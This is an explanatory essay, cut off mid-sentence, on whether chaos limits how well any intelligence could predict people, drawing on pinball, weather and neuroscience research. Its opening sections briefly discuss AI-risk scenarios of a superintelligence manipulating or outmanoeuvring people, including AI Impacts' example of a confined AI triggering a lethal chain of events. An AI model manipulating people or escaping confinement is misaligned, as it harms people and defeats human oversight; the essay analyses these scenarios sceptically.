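# Whether chaos and computational irreducibility limit any intelligence's ability to predict people

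## The question and the terms it needs

The debate over how far any mind could predict what people do often starts from a thought experiment by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *Essay on probabilities* (1814), he imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and could do the necessary calculations. For this intellect "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Laplace included human choices in this. Even the freest will, he wrote, needs a motive that determines it, and a choice seems arbitrary only to someone who has lost sight of the reasons. He took astronomy as his model. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single body and predicted that it would return around the start of 1759. Laplace supposed that the same regularity holds everywhere, down to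 the path of one molecule of air, but he thought that humans would always remain infinitely far from such foresight.

Advanced AI has made the thought experiment practical, because some accounts of AI risk involve a machine that predicts people's reactions well enough to manipulate or outmanoeuvre them. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, question whether any machine could do this. They define a superintelligence as a mind with any amount of cognitive ability, computing power and memory that still obeys physical law. They argue that even this mind would face "low ceilings", tasks so hard that no amount of intelligence makes anyone very good at them, and that some predictions about the human brain are among these tasks. AI Impacts, the research group that published the essay, compares three games in a companion page, *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos*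 (2023). Almost anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly. The best chess program has been stronger than the best human since 1997, so human play was clearly well short of the best possible. In pinball, no player of any kind can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times on its way back.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without relying on chaos. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they propose that forecasting and persuasion have a high "irreducible error", because the events are partly random, and that human performance is already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic expects events to prove both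 predictions wrong. The claim that irreducible error is high and the claim that people are close to the limit need separate evidence, because people could be far from even a low limit. A LessWrong reader raised a similar objection in reply to *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, arguing that machines might far surpass people and still be a long way from knowing everything.

### The argument in steps

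Laid out in order, the argument from chaos runs as follows.

1. People depend on processes that amplify small uncertainties. The usual name for such amplification is chaos, in which tiny differences in a system's starting state grow exponentially even though its rules leave nothing to chance. Recordings from single neurons, small networks and whole brains bear on this claim. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews many of them and finds that both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour seem possible at every scale, from molecules to societies.
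2. Nobody can remove all of the uncertainty. Every instrument has finite precision, and heat and quantum effects set a floor below which no measurement can go. The evidence comes from physics, together with estimates of how quickly an error the size of an atom becomes visible. For pinball, Heninger (2023) puts it at about 12 bounces.
3. So nobody can forecast people's behaviour far ahead. Where a brain is behaving chaotically, AI Impacts estimate, even the most exact copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. Studies that try to predict life outcomes, choices, markets and world events, and then score the attempts, test this conclusion more directly. Computational irreducibility offers a separate route to it: the results of some processes may be out of reach in substantially fewer steps than the processes themselves take.
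4. So plans that rely on such forecasts fail. AI Impacts give the example of a confined AI whose remark changes the tone of voice its listener uses with the next person, which sets off a chain of events ending in nanofactories that can kill everyone. They call this kind of story ridiculous, and grant that few people's worries depend on it. Experiments on persuasion bear on the more ordinary versions, as does the engineering practice of steering unstable systems by frequent small corrections.

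Much of the criticism targets the inference marked by "so". Chaos in some neurons need not make the behaviour that matters chaotic, because the disturbances may average out before they affect it. AI Impacts leaves this open, and concedes that the strong version of the claim, that nobody could foresee anything about people in the long run, is "clearly false". A reply to *You can't predict a game of pinball* adds that the more an agent can control outcomes, the less its plans depend on accurate long-range forecasts.

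*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* raises a different objection, that the argument proves too much. If "superintelligence" were replaced with "humans", the same reasoning would show that humans cannot carry out plans, which they plainly can. A defender therefore has to add the premise that people have already found most of the regularity in the world and that what remains is close to pure chaos. That premise is much harder to establish than the existence of chaos, and it must still leave room for the progress that everyone expects humans to keep making.

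Both sides tend to confuse three different claims. The first is that nobody can predict something, which applies to every possible predictor. The second is that nobody has predicted it yet, which concerns present data and methods, and next year's data may overturn it. The third is that nobody can control it. This does not follow from unpredictability, since small, well-timed corrections can hold some chaotic systems on course.

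### Four things one may want to predict

"Predicting people" covers several tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. A forecaster studying voting might predict a single act, such as whether a particular woman will vote next Tuesday, or a tendency, such as how often she votes over twenty years. The forecaster might also predict the average of a crowd, such as turnout in her city, or the response to an intervention, such as how much a reminder letter would raise her chance of voting or the city's turnout.

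Single acts are usually harder to predict than tendencies, because the accidents that affect one occasion (a cold, a late train) partly cancel out over many occasions. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used survey data on American children from birth to age nine to predict 484 outcomes at age fifteen. They expected good grades in most classes to be easier to predict than an A in mathematics. Composite scales, which merge several survey answers into one measure, were more predictable than the other outcomes. A randomly chosen scale had a better prediction score than a randomly chosen outcome of another kind 66% of the time. However, the two groups overlapped a good deal, and most outcomes in both were hard to predict.

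Accidents also cancel out across a crowd. In a later chapter of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, Laplace advises the investigator to make more observations until the disturbing causes cancel out and the mean result becomes clear. This works when the accidents are independent. A storm on polling day keeps thousands of people at home at once, so averaging over the city doesn't remove its effect.

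The response to an intervention is a different target because it compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise. A forecaster may predict turnout very well from past elections without knowing how sending voters a letter would affect it. Even a campaign that has shown in a proper experiment that letters raise turnout may be unable to name one person who voted because of them. Heninger and Johnson suggest that unpredictability protects people from manipulation, by which they mean precise, long-term control over a particular person. That control requires knowing how the person will respond to a given message, whereas an advertiser who only wants to shift the average response needs to know far less.

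### Why determinism does not imply predictability

Laplace's picture combines determinism and predictability, which philosophers now separate. Carl Hoefer's *Causal Determinism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines determinism as the thesis that the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Predictability is about what somebody could work out in advance. Karl Popper, among others, defined determinism in terms of prediction, which Hoefer regards as a mistake. Hoefer argues that no intelligence within the world could have the computing power to predict the world's whole future, and that chaos may prevent a finite intelligence from predicting even a small part of the world for a limited time.

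*Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (Caprara and Vulpiani, 2016) illustrates the difference between determinism and predictability with a simple rule. The rule takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. It is deterministic because the starting number fixes every later one. In binary, doubling moves the point one place to the right, so each step removes the leading digit. Someone who has measured the first twenty binary digits can follow the number for a while, but after twenty steps all the measured digits are gone and they know nothing about where it is. A swinging pendulum is also deterministic, but its position is easy to calculate far in advance.

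Even distinguished physicists have confused determinism with predictability. In a 1986 lecture marking 300 years of Newton's *Principia*, Sir James Lighthill apologised on behalf of his colleagues for having misled the public about the determinism of Newtonian systems. Caprara and Vulpiani reply that these systems are still deterministic, and that chaos refuted only the belief that one could always predict them. What chaos adds to unpredictability is not fully settled. In *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?* (2009), Werndl examines the common belief that chaotic systems are unpredictable in a way that other deterministic systems are not, and questions the usual accounts of the difference.

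Predictability doesn't require determinism either, since a world with real chance in it can be highly predictable in places. Physicists cannot predict when a single radioactive atom will decay, but they know how long half of the atoms in a large sample will take to decay. We can also ask how well people can forecast the universe without settling whether it is deterministic. Caprara and Vulpiani recount an argument by the physicist Nico van Kampen that observation could never decide the matter. In his thought experiment, events in one world happen by chance, and a second world copies each of them, by strict rule, a million years later. The inhabitants of both have exactly the same experiences, so they could not tell which world they were in.

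A person's behaviour may be impossible to forecast even if their brain is a deterministic machine, so repeated failures to predict someone do not show that they are free from physical law.

### Paths, chance and ceilings

A path prediction states exactly what will happen, for instance that it will rain at noon on 3 June next year. A statistical prediction gives probabilities, such as that it rains on one June day in three. Chaos makes path predictions impossible after some time, but statistical predictions often remain possible. However, Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems the statistics drift unpredictably or depend on how the system started, so even the probabilities can't be predicted.

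Errors also come in two kinds. Epistemic error comes from lack of knowledge, and more knowledge would remove it. Aleatoric error, from the Latin for dice, would remain with all obtainable knowledge. Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, write the outcome as

*y* = *f*\*(*x*) + *ε*

where *x* stands for every relevant fact, perfectly measured, *f*\* for the true relation between those facts and the outcome, and *ε* for the aleatoric remainder. Actual forecasters fall short of *f*\*(*x*) in several ways. They use the wrong model, they lack some of the facts or measure them badly, and they train on faulty records of the outcome. All of these errors are epistemic.

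The line between chance and missing knowledge depends on who is predicting. A coin toss is chance to a bystander, but less so to someone with a high-speed camera that captures the coin's speed and spin. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the coin to argue that the distinction is clear only within a given model of the situation. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts this for many practical cases but makes an exception for radioactive decay and quantum measurement, where the laws of physics rule out a better-informed predictor. How well anyone could predict human behaviour therefore depends a good deal on whether its surprises come more from missing information, as with the coin, or from physical chance, as with radioactive decay.

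More data does not always reduce epistemic error either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes ignorance that no amount of the usual data would reduce, but that one observation of a different kind would end. If nobody has tried to bribe an official, decades of records about him may give no indication of whether he would take a bribe, though a single offer could settle the question. Forecasts of how people will respond to something new are especially prone to this problem.

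The predictive ceiling is the best score that any predictor could reach on a task, given the chance in the outcome; for calls of a fair coin that nobody can inspect, it is 50% correct. Studies of human behaviour often express the score as R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

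A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average. Scores on new cases can fall below 0. Cantrell and colleagues reached 0.62 for a teenager's measured height, but the median across all their outcomes was 0.03.

A small calculation shows how these terms fit together. Suppose that half the voters in a town of 10,000 each have an 80% chance of voting, the other half each have a 20% chance, and the rest is pure luck. A predictor who knows every voter's chance exactly has an average squared error of 0.16, against 0.25 for someone who always guesses the average, so the ceiling on R² is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. Although that ceiling is low, the same predictor can correctly predict whether someone will vote about four times out of five, and if the voters' luck is independent, total turnout will nearly always be within about 80 of 5,000. If some of the "luck" was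 in fact influenza, a predictor who also knows who is ill will make smaller errors. Part of the error that seemed aleatoric was then epistemic, and the ceiling is higher than 0.36.

The ceiling on predictability also depends on the question. Yan and Rahal note that a person's vote is easier to predict for the next election than for the one three elections away, and that predicting whether someone will have a child is a different task from predicting when. They also doubt that anyone can tell where a ceiling lies, because nobody can measure the aleatoric error separately or know what data and methods will become available. They therefore take a low score to show only what is hard to predict with current information. Heninger and Johnson instead hope to derive a ceiling from physics, without relying on prediction scores. This works if someone can prove that the system is chaotic. They acknowledge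 that such proofs are harder to find for messier systems, and that the question of how much chaos shapes the brain as a whole is still partly unsolved.

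## How small errors grow, from pinball to the weather

Chaos limits a forecast only if small errors grow large within the time the forecaster wants to predict. Physicists can calculate the limit for a few simple systems, and meteorologists have spent sixty years estimating it for the atmosphere.

### The growth rate and the horizon

Take two copies of a chaotic system whose states differ at first by a small amount δ₀. While the gap between them is small, it grows on average as

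δ(*t*) ≈ δ₀ e^(λ*t*)

where *t* is time and λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby states move apart. A positive λ means chaos. If λ is negative, the copies converge and early errors die out. One copy can stand for the real system, and the other for a forecaster's perfect model of it, started from a slightly wrong measurement. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of size Δ, the forecast stays useful until δ₀ e^(λ*T*) = Δ. Solving for *T* gives

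*T* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

When Δ equals the typical gap between two randomly chosen states of the system, *T* is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than the long-run average.

Because the starting error is inside a logarithm, large improvements in measurement lengthen the forecast only a little. An error doubles every 0.69/λ. RealClimate (2008), a website written by climate scientists, points out that each halving of the starting error extends the forecast by just one doubling time. Under the number-doubling rule described earlier, following the number for 40 steps instead of 20 requires a starting measurement about a million times more precise.

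The exponent is a long-run average, and the growth rate varies from one state to the next. The Oxford physicist Tim Palmer illustrates this with a simple model of convection in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (2024). He draws a small ring of uncertainty around each of several starting points and follows the rings forward in time. One ring doesn't grow at all, while another soon spreads so widely that the forecast is worthless. Weather services deal with this by running an ensemble, typically 50 forecasts from almost identical starting states. The more the forecasts spread apart, the less predictable the atmosphere is that day.

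### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger calculates the growth of errors on an idealised pinball table. It has three round disks of radius *R*, at least a distance *L* apart, and a ball that moves without friction and bounces perfectly. Suppose that the ball's path is off by a tiny sideways distance d*b*. Because the disk is curved, the ball meets a slightly different slope from the one the forecaster expected. If the path passes the disk's centre at a distance *b*, it hits the surface at an angle θ given by *b* = *R* sin θ, so the error in the angle is dθ = d*b*/(*R* cos θ). The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrives, which doubles the error in its direction to 2dθ. On the way to the next disk, the real and predicted paths therefore move apart by at least 2*L* dθ. Since cos θ is never greater than 1,

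new error ≥ (2*L*/*R*) × old error

With disks of radius 2 cm set 5 cm apart, each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5, which makes λ at least ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. At that minimum rate, twelve bounces multiply the error by 5¹², about 244 million. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, roughly the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a disk. The forecaster can then no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

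Measuring the ball's starting position 1,000 times more precisely would extend the prediction by about 4 bounces (ln 1,000/ln 5). Someone who can place the ball only to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for about 3 bounces. A machine with atomic precision, a million times finer, could predict 8 or 9 more. That is a big advantage in pinball, but tiny compared with the difference in precision.

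Heninger takes the width of an atom as the limit on measurement, or noise floor, and justifies it with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which fixing an object's position more exactly makes its speed less certain. For something as heavy as a pinball, the principle is much less strict than Heninger suggests. If an 80-gram ball moves at a metre per second, quantum mechanics allows a sideways precision of around 10⁻¹⁷ m over one 5 cm flight. In practice heat sets a higher floor, because the atoms in the ball and the disks are always jiggling, and a surface made of atoms isn't a perfect circle at that scale. Heninger's argument still holds, because even measuring down to the quantum floor, which is ten million times lower than the atomic one, would extend the prediction by only 10 bounces.

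A full quantum calculation would not fix the forecast either. Quantum mechanics describes the ball by a wave packet, a small region in which an observer might find it. The centre of the packet follows the ordinary path, but the packet widens with each bounce at the same rate as the classical error, until the ball could be almost anywhere on the table. The theory then gives only probabilities for where the ball is, and no amount of intelligence can turn them into a path. The forecaster already knows the rules of the game, which are simple geometry, so intelligence can improve the forecast only through better instruments. Good players get around the problem by keeping the ball in parts of the table where its motion isn't chaotic.

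### Why many scales make prediction harder

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered the same sensitivity by accident, when he tried to repeat a computer simulation from starting values that differed only in their last decimal places. The two runs soon had nothing in common. *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) showed that slightly different starting states of a simple convection model can evolve into considerably different ones. Because nobody can observe the whole atmosphere exactly, Lorenz concluded that "precise very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent" (quoted in Science News, *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years*).

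The horizon formula still applies to that model, so a forecaster can look as far ahead as they like if they make the starting error small enough. Six years later, in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), Lorenz argued that in some fluids two slightly different states will become as different as two randomly chosen ones within a fixed time, however small the initial difference. He proposed that the real atmosphere behaves this way. Palmer thinks Lorenz meant this fixed limit by the butterfly effect, a phrase that comes from Lorenz's 1972 talk on whether a butterfly in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. *The real butterfly effect* (2014), which Palmer wrote with two colleagues, uses that name for the limit to distinguish it from ordinary sensitive dependence.

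The limit arises because air moves on many scales at once, and errors in the smaller motions grow faster. In the 1972 talk, Lorenz noted that errors in the position and strength of a cyclone double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside the cyclone double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds faster still. If a forecaster observes everything above a certain size perfectly and nothing below it, the errors in the small eddies soon reach their full size and spoil the forecast of eddies twice as large. Errors in those eddies then spoil the forecast of eddies twice as large again, and so on up to the cyclone. The cyclone forecast lasts for the sum of these growth times.

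In the standard theory of three-dimensional turbulence, the time that an eddy of size ℓ takes to turn over is proportional to ℓ^(2/3). Halving the size therefore multiplies the growth time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the largest scale has a growth time τ, and the forecaster observes ever smaller scales without end, the horizon is

*T* = τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = τ/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ

Infinitely many improvements add up to a finite gain. If the largest scale is 1,000 km and its growth time is five days, the horizon is 13.5 days. A forecaster who already observes everything down to 2 km would gain only about three hours by observing all the smaller motions. Palmer uses a ratio of one half to keep the arithmetic simple, which means that a model whose forecasts are good for 7 days can never go beyond 14, however fine its grid. In pinball, by contrast, the horizon keeps growing as the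 starting error shrinks, though very slowly.

The result depends on the slope of the fluid's energy spectrum, which describes how its energy is spread over the scales. The sum above assumes a slope of −5/3. If the slope is −3, small eddies turn over no faster than large ones, the sum becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + …, and the horizon has no limit. The atmosphere's slope is close to −3 for large weather systems and −5/3 for small ones. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* identifies this as the main objection to the 1969 model, since Lorenz emphasised results that used −5/3 at the larger scales too. He estimated a horizon of about an hour for single cumulus clouds, a few days for systems like cyclones, and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

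The theory is also unproven because, when Palmer wrote in 2024, nobody knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, have such a limit. Not every small disturbance grows, either. Physics Today's *Butterfly effects* (2024), a letter in response to Palmer, argues that a real butterfly could not cause a tornado, because friction between air molecules would damp a disturbance at such a small scale.

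### The two-week limit

The claim that nobody can forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead is older than Lorenz's 1969 paper, though textbooks often credit him with it. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Charney's group found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere, and extrapolated from this a limit of about two weeks. At that rate an error grows only sevenfold in two weeks, and by the simple horizon formula, halving the starting error would have added five days. The two-week figure alone was therefore not evidence of an absolute limit.

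Errors grew faster in later models. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, reported doubling times of two to four days and combined them with his argument about scales. Errors in the smallest motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they cause errors at the larger scales of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind, and these double every three days as if they had been there from the start. Lorenz inferred an absolute limit on prediction of "a few weeks".

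Actual forecasts have improved a great deal since then. Meteorologists usually call a forecast useful while the correlation between predicted and observed departures from the seasonal average is above 0.6. By that standard, the best forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) were useful up to about 7 days ahead in the late 1980s and about 10 days ahead thirty years later.

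In *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2018), Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared simulations from ECMWF's 9-km model with each other to find out how much forecasts can still improve. They started ten slightly different 20-day simulations on each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set, the starting differences were as large as the real uncertainty in current observations. In the other, they were a tenth of that size. The first set reached its maximum divergence after 10 to 12 days, and the second after 14 to 15 days. In one simulation from the second set, a tiny change at the start turned a 15-day forecast for the United States into one of extreme cold. A pair of simulations with a different, 3-km American model showed similar error growth over ten days.

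Zhang and colleagues fitted their results with an equation that extends one from Lorenz (1982):

dε/d*t* = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the error as a fraction of its maximum, and α is the ordinary exponential growth rate. The term β represents a steady supply of new error from small-scale processes such as storm clouds, and the factor (1 − ε) makes growth level off. While ε is small, the equation behaves as if the starting error, ε₀, were ε₀ + β/α. Once ε₀ is far below β/α, reducing it further barely extends the forecast. According to the fitted curve, cutting the starting error to 10⁻¹⁰ would add only hours, or even minutes, to the forecast compared with the tenfold reduction.

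Better observations could therefore extend present forecasts by up to five days, but further improvements would add almost nothing. The estimated limit was much shorter for small features. It was less than 3 days for features smaller than 200 km, less than 5 days for those smaller than 400 km, and less than 10 days for those smaller than 1,000 km.

These estimates have two weaknesses. The simulations tested only the tenfold reduction, so the claim about smaller errors is an extrapolation from the equation. The simulations also measure how fast runs of the same model diverge from each other, which matches the real atmosphere only if the model's physics is right. Two other meteorologists, Žagar and Szunyogh, questioned the methods and experiments in a published comment, and Sun and others responded in *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020).

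Errors at the smallest scales may also matter less in practice than in theory. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied ensemble forecasts of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were greatest at the longest wavelengths. Regional forecasts may therefore often fail because of slight errors in the large-scale pattern, well before errors from the smallest eddies have spread to larger scales. Better observations can reduce these large-scale errors.

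### Weather models that learn from data

Since about 2022, neural networks have matched or beaten the best physics-based models at forecasts of up to two weeks, using a tiny fraction of the computation. They learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. Each network takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state some hours later, and then uses that prediction as its next input. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues report in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* (2026) that the networks have recently begun to rival physics-based models at probabilistic forecasts about a month ahead.

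Vonich and Hakim used one of these networks, GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. They took 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and asked whether a slightly different starting state would have produced a better forecast. For each one, they ran GraphCast forward, compared the forecast with the actual weather, calculated how each input had contributed to the error, adjusted the inputs, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in weather observations, and they cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim fitted a longer period, 32 days, using more precise arithmetic. These forecasts stayed above the usual 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days and had some detectable skill for 33.

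No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the later weather to find the starting state. This is a great advantage in a chaotic system, where small differences at the start become large ones later, so the later states can be used to work out the start very precisely. Someone who knew exactly where a pinball went on its twelfth bounce could work out its starting position to about the width of an atom. According to Vonich and Hakim, their work shows only that such starting states exist, and finding them in real time is an open problem.

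It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from correcting the starting state and how much from compensating for GraphCast's own errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted states to a second network, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Part of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two time points that GraphCast uses and has no inputs for vertical wind or rainfall. But much of the gain seems specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim also consider whether their method works like an adversarial attack, in which tiny, meaningless changes to an input push a neural network towards a chosen output. They doubt it, partly because the average adjustment makes physical sense. It strengthens the Hadley circulation, the rising and sinking of air in the tropics, which other research suggests the reconstructed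 weather data understate.

If the standard theory were right, they argue, no starting state should give a skilful forecast of the real atmosphere a month ahead. They suggest that errors in small motions may affect large weather patterns only weakly. If so, large patterns could be forecast roughly twice as far ahead, but chaos would remain, since errors in GraphCast itself double about once a day.

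Other research has found that these networks lack the mechanism in dispute, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about the atmosphere from them. In a physics-based model, very small starting errors grow much faster than larger ones during the first day or two, but in the networks, errors of every size grow at the same modest rate. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced this to coarse-graining, which means describing a system by a few large-scale quantities without the fine detail. The training data contain no small eddies and skip over fast changes, so the networks learn a smoother atmosphere than the real one.

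The researchers tested the explanation on a simple mathematical model with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which stand for small-scale motion. They trained 12 networks of identical design on different selections of data from this model. A network trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, predicted them well and showed no butterfly effect. Another, trained on all the variables at the shortest interval, reproduced error growth almost as rapid as the true system's, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. The first network's Lyapunov exponent was about one-eighth of the true system's. By the horizon formula, two runs of that network with slightly different starts would take about eight times as long to drift apart as two such runs of the true system.

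Hassanzadeh and colleagues then tested Pangu-Weather, which has four versions that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days. As the step became shorter, error growth also looked more like the butterfly effect. This result is harder to interpret than the one from the simple model. The 1-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day, so it has many more chances to add errors of its own, and it also produced small-scale variation that the training data hardly contain. The experiments with 12 networks are stronger evidence because changing the content of the data made a difference even when the time step stayed the same.

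Leaving out detail can improve a network's forecasts, even though adding detail usually improves a physics-based model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small eddies on large patterns, so it doesn't have to simulate individual eddies and make errors that would then spread. They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. When a physics-based simulation runs backwards, its errors grow out of control almost at once, because friction, which normally smooths out differences, magnifies them instead. The network's reconstructions of the past were still useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for its forecasts. It had evidently learned a system with much less friction and much slower error growth than the real atmosphere.

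Newer networks produce a range of possible forecasts instead of a single one. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using 50 forecasts from each over five days in June 2021. For large patterns, the spread among the forecasts grew realistically, and in all four systems the largest uncertainty moved from small scales to large ones. But the fast early growth of small errors was missing, most clearly in NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with physical equations. At a scale of about 400 km, its forecasts began with less than a tenth of the spread in ECMWF's ensemble and did not catch up. The other three began with the full spread at that scale, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they would treat a much smaller error. It also used only one starting date, so the results may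 not generalize.

Coarse-graining has helped the networks get close to the ceiling, but there is no sign that it raises the ceiling. The best version of Pangu-Weather is useful for about as long as the best physics-based forecasts, and well short of two weeks. The networks did refute an earlier claim that forecasting the weather purely from past data was impossible. Some researchers had estimated that it would require about 10³⁰ years of records, because they assumed that the forecaster must find a past state that closely matches the present one in every respect. Networks that learn general patterns and ignore most of the detail needed only forty years of records. The researchers had mistaken a limit on one method for a limit on all forecasting from data.

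### When averages stay predictable

Under the number-doubling rule, the sequence from a typical starting number is below 0.5 half the time and above it the other half, so its statistics are easy to predict even though nobody can say where it will be after a hundred steps. In weather forecasting, averages also remain predictable for longer than single events. Researchers at ECMWF examined how long probabilistic forecasts for wider areas or longer periods beat the seasonal average. Vonich and Hakim cite one such estimate, that ensemble forecasts remain skillful for about 23 days.

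Predicting the statistics works best when a system has only one long-run pattern of behaviour and the conditions stay the same. In his 1975 paper, Lorenz called a system "transitive" if it settles into the same long-run statistics wherever it starts, and "intransitive" if it has two or more possible sets of statistics and keeps one for ever, depending on where it starts. He was most interested in "almost intransitive" systems, which keep to one pattern for a very long time and then switch to another. He mentioned a conjecture that the climate behaves like this, with ice ages and warm periods as the two patterns. Someone living in a warm period can safely predict that the next century will not be an ice age, but they could learn little from thousands of years of warm weather about what an ice age is like or when the next one will start.

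Statistics also become unreliable when the system is non-stationary, meaning that its underlying conditions change. Lorenz distinguished between predicting how the climate will develop over time and predicting how it would respond to some change, such as a doubling of carbon dioxide. He concluded that the second task gets harder as the first gets easier. If the climate stays in one state for centuries, a century of data, real or simulated, is a poor guide to its full range of behaviour. Beucler and colleagues see the same difficulty for neural networks. A network that forecasts next week's weather very well has learned from the climate of the past few decades, but no observations exist for many of the future conditions that climate scientists ask about. Physics-based models can still outperform such networks on record-breaking extremes.

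### From the atmosphere to people

Of these results, the logarithm in the horizon formula applies most securely to people. If some process in a person's brain or life magnifies errors exponentially, then each tenfold improvement in measurement adds only the same fixed amount of time to the forecast, and the noise floor eventually stops the gains. This applies to a superintelligence too. But calculating an actual horizon requires values for λ and δ₀, and nobody has equations for a person from which to obtain them.

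The weather also shows that one system can have many prediction horizons. A single cloud is predictable for about an hour and a cyclone for days, even though the cyclone contains many clouds. In the same way, the exact firing of someone's neurons might be unpredictable after a second while their job, their language and the way they usually vote remain predictable for years. The horizon depends on whether small disturbances spread to larger scales or die out. Errors at the scale of clouds reach the cyclone within days, but friction probably damps the disturbance from a butterfly's wings before it can spread. Much of daily life also damps disturbances. Someone who misses a bus normally catches the next one and still spends the day at work, so the effective λ is negative for predicting where they spend the day. Other disturbances grow, as when a chance meeting at the bus stop leads to a marriage.

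Neither the two-week figure nor the sum that gives a fixed limit has a counterpart for people. The sum requires a particular relation between an eddy's size and its speed, and physicists have measured that relation in fluids. People also contain fast processes inside slower ones, but nobody has found a similar law for how errors pass from neurons to decisions or from decisions to careers.

Meteorologists know the equations that govern the atmosphere, have instruments all over the world and can check their forecasts every day, and the weather doesn't react to what they predict. They still can't predict it more than two weeks ahead, and chaos is a likely reason. A failed forecast about a person is much weaker evidence of a limit on prediction, because the forecaster usually lacked most of the relevant facts.

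The results on coarse-graining weaken one argument that people are unpredictable, which is that predicting a person would require simulating their brain. Networks that leave out nearly all the detail of individual eddies forecast cyclones better than networks that track more of it, and a model given a person's habits and circumstances but nothing about their neurons might have a similar advantage. Like those networks, it would be least reliable under conditions unlike those it was trained on, such as when someone tried something on the person that nobody had tried before.

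## Noise and chaos in the brain

Chance molecular events in a person's brain can change what the person does only if their effects pass from a molecule to a neuron, from the neuron to a network, and from the network to a decision. At each step the effects may grow or average out. Neuroscientists have measured several of these steps, but nobody has traced an effect from a single molecule to a human choice.

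### Random molecules and irregular neurons

A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. If the voltage rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels to the neurons it connects to. Two molecular processes make this partly random. The membrane contains ion channels, proteins that let charged atoms through, and heat jostles each channel open and shut at unpredictable moments. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, an arriving spike often fails to release any of the chemical transmitter that affects the next cell. AI Impacts argues that not even a superintelligence could track the underlying motion of atoms. Tracking it would let a being sort fast molecules from slow ones, and so break the second law of thermodynamics.

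Some of this randomness averages out within the cell. If a patch of membrane has *N* channels, each open half the time, the number open typically differs from its average by a fraction 1/√*N*, which is 10% for 100 channels and 1% for 10,000. Channel noise therefore matters most when the voltage is close to the threshold. In 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski repeatedly injected the same electric current into rat cortical neurons. The spike times repeated to within a millisecond when the current fluctuated as natural input does, but drifted when it was steady. This suggests that most of the irregularity in a living brain comes from the signals that neurons receive, including the effects of failed synapses, and little from the firing mechanism.

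The eye both amplifies molecular events and filters them. A single photon can trigger a response in a rod cell, so a quantum event can start a signal in the nervous system. But according to AI Impacts, the retina doesn't seem to signal the brain until close to ten photons have arrived.

A neuron can also fire irregularly without any molecular noise. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre half a millimetre wide, with the equation

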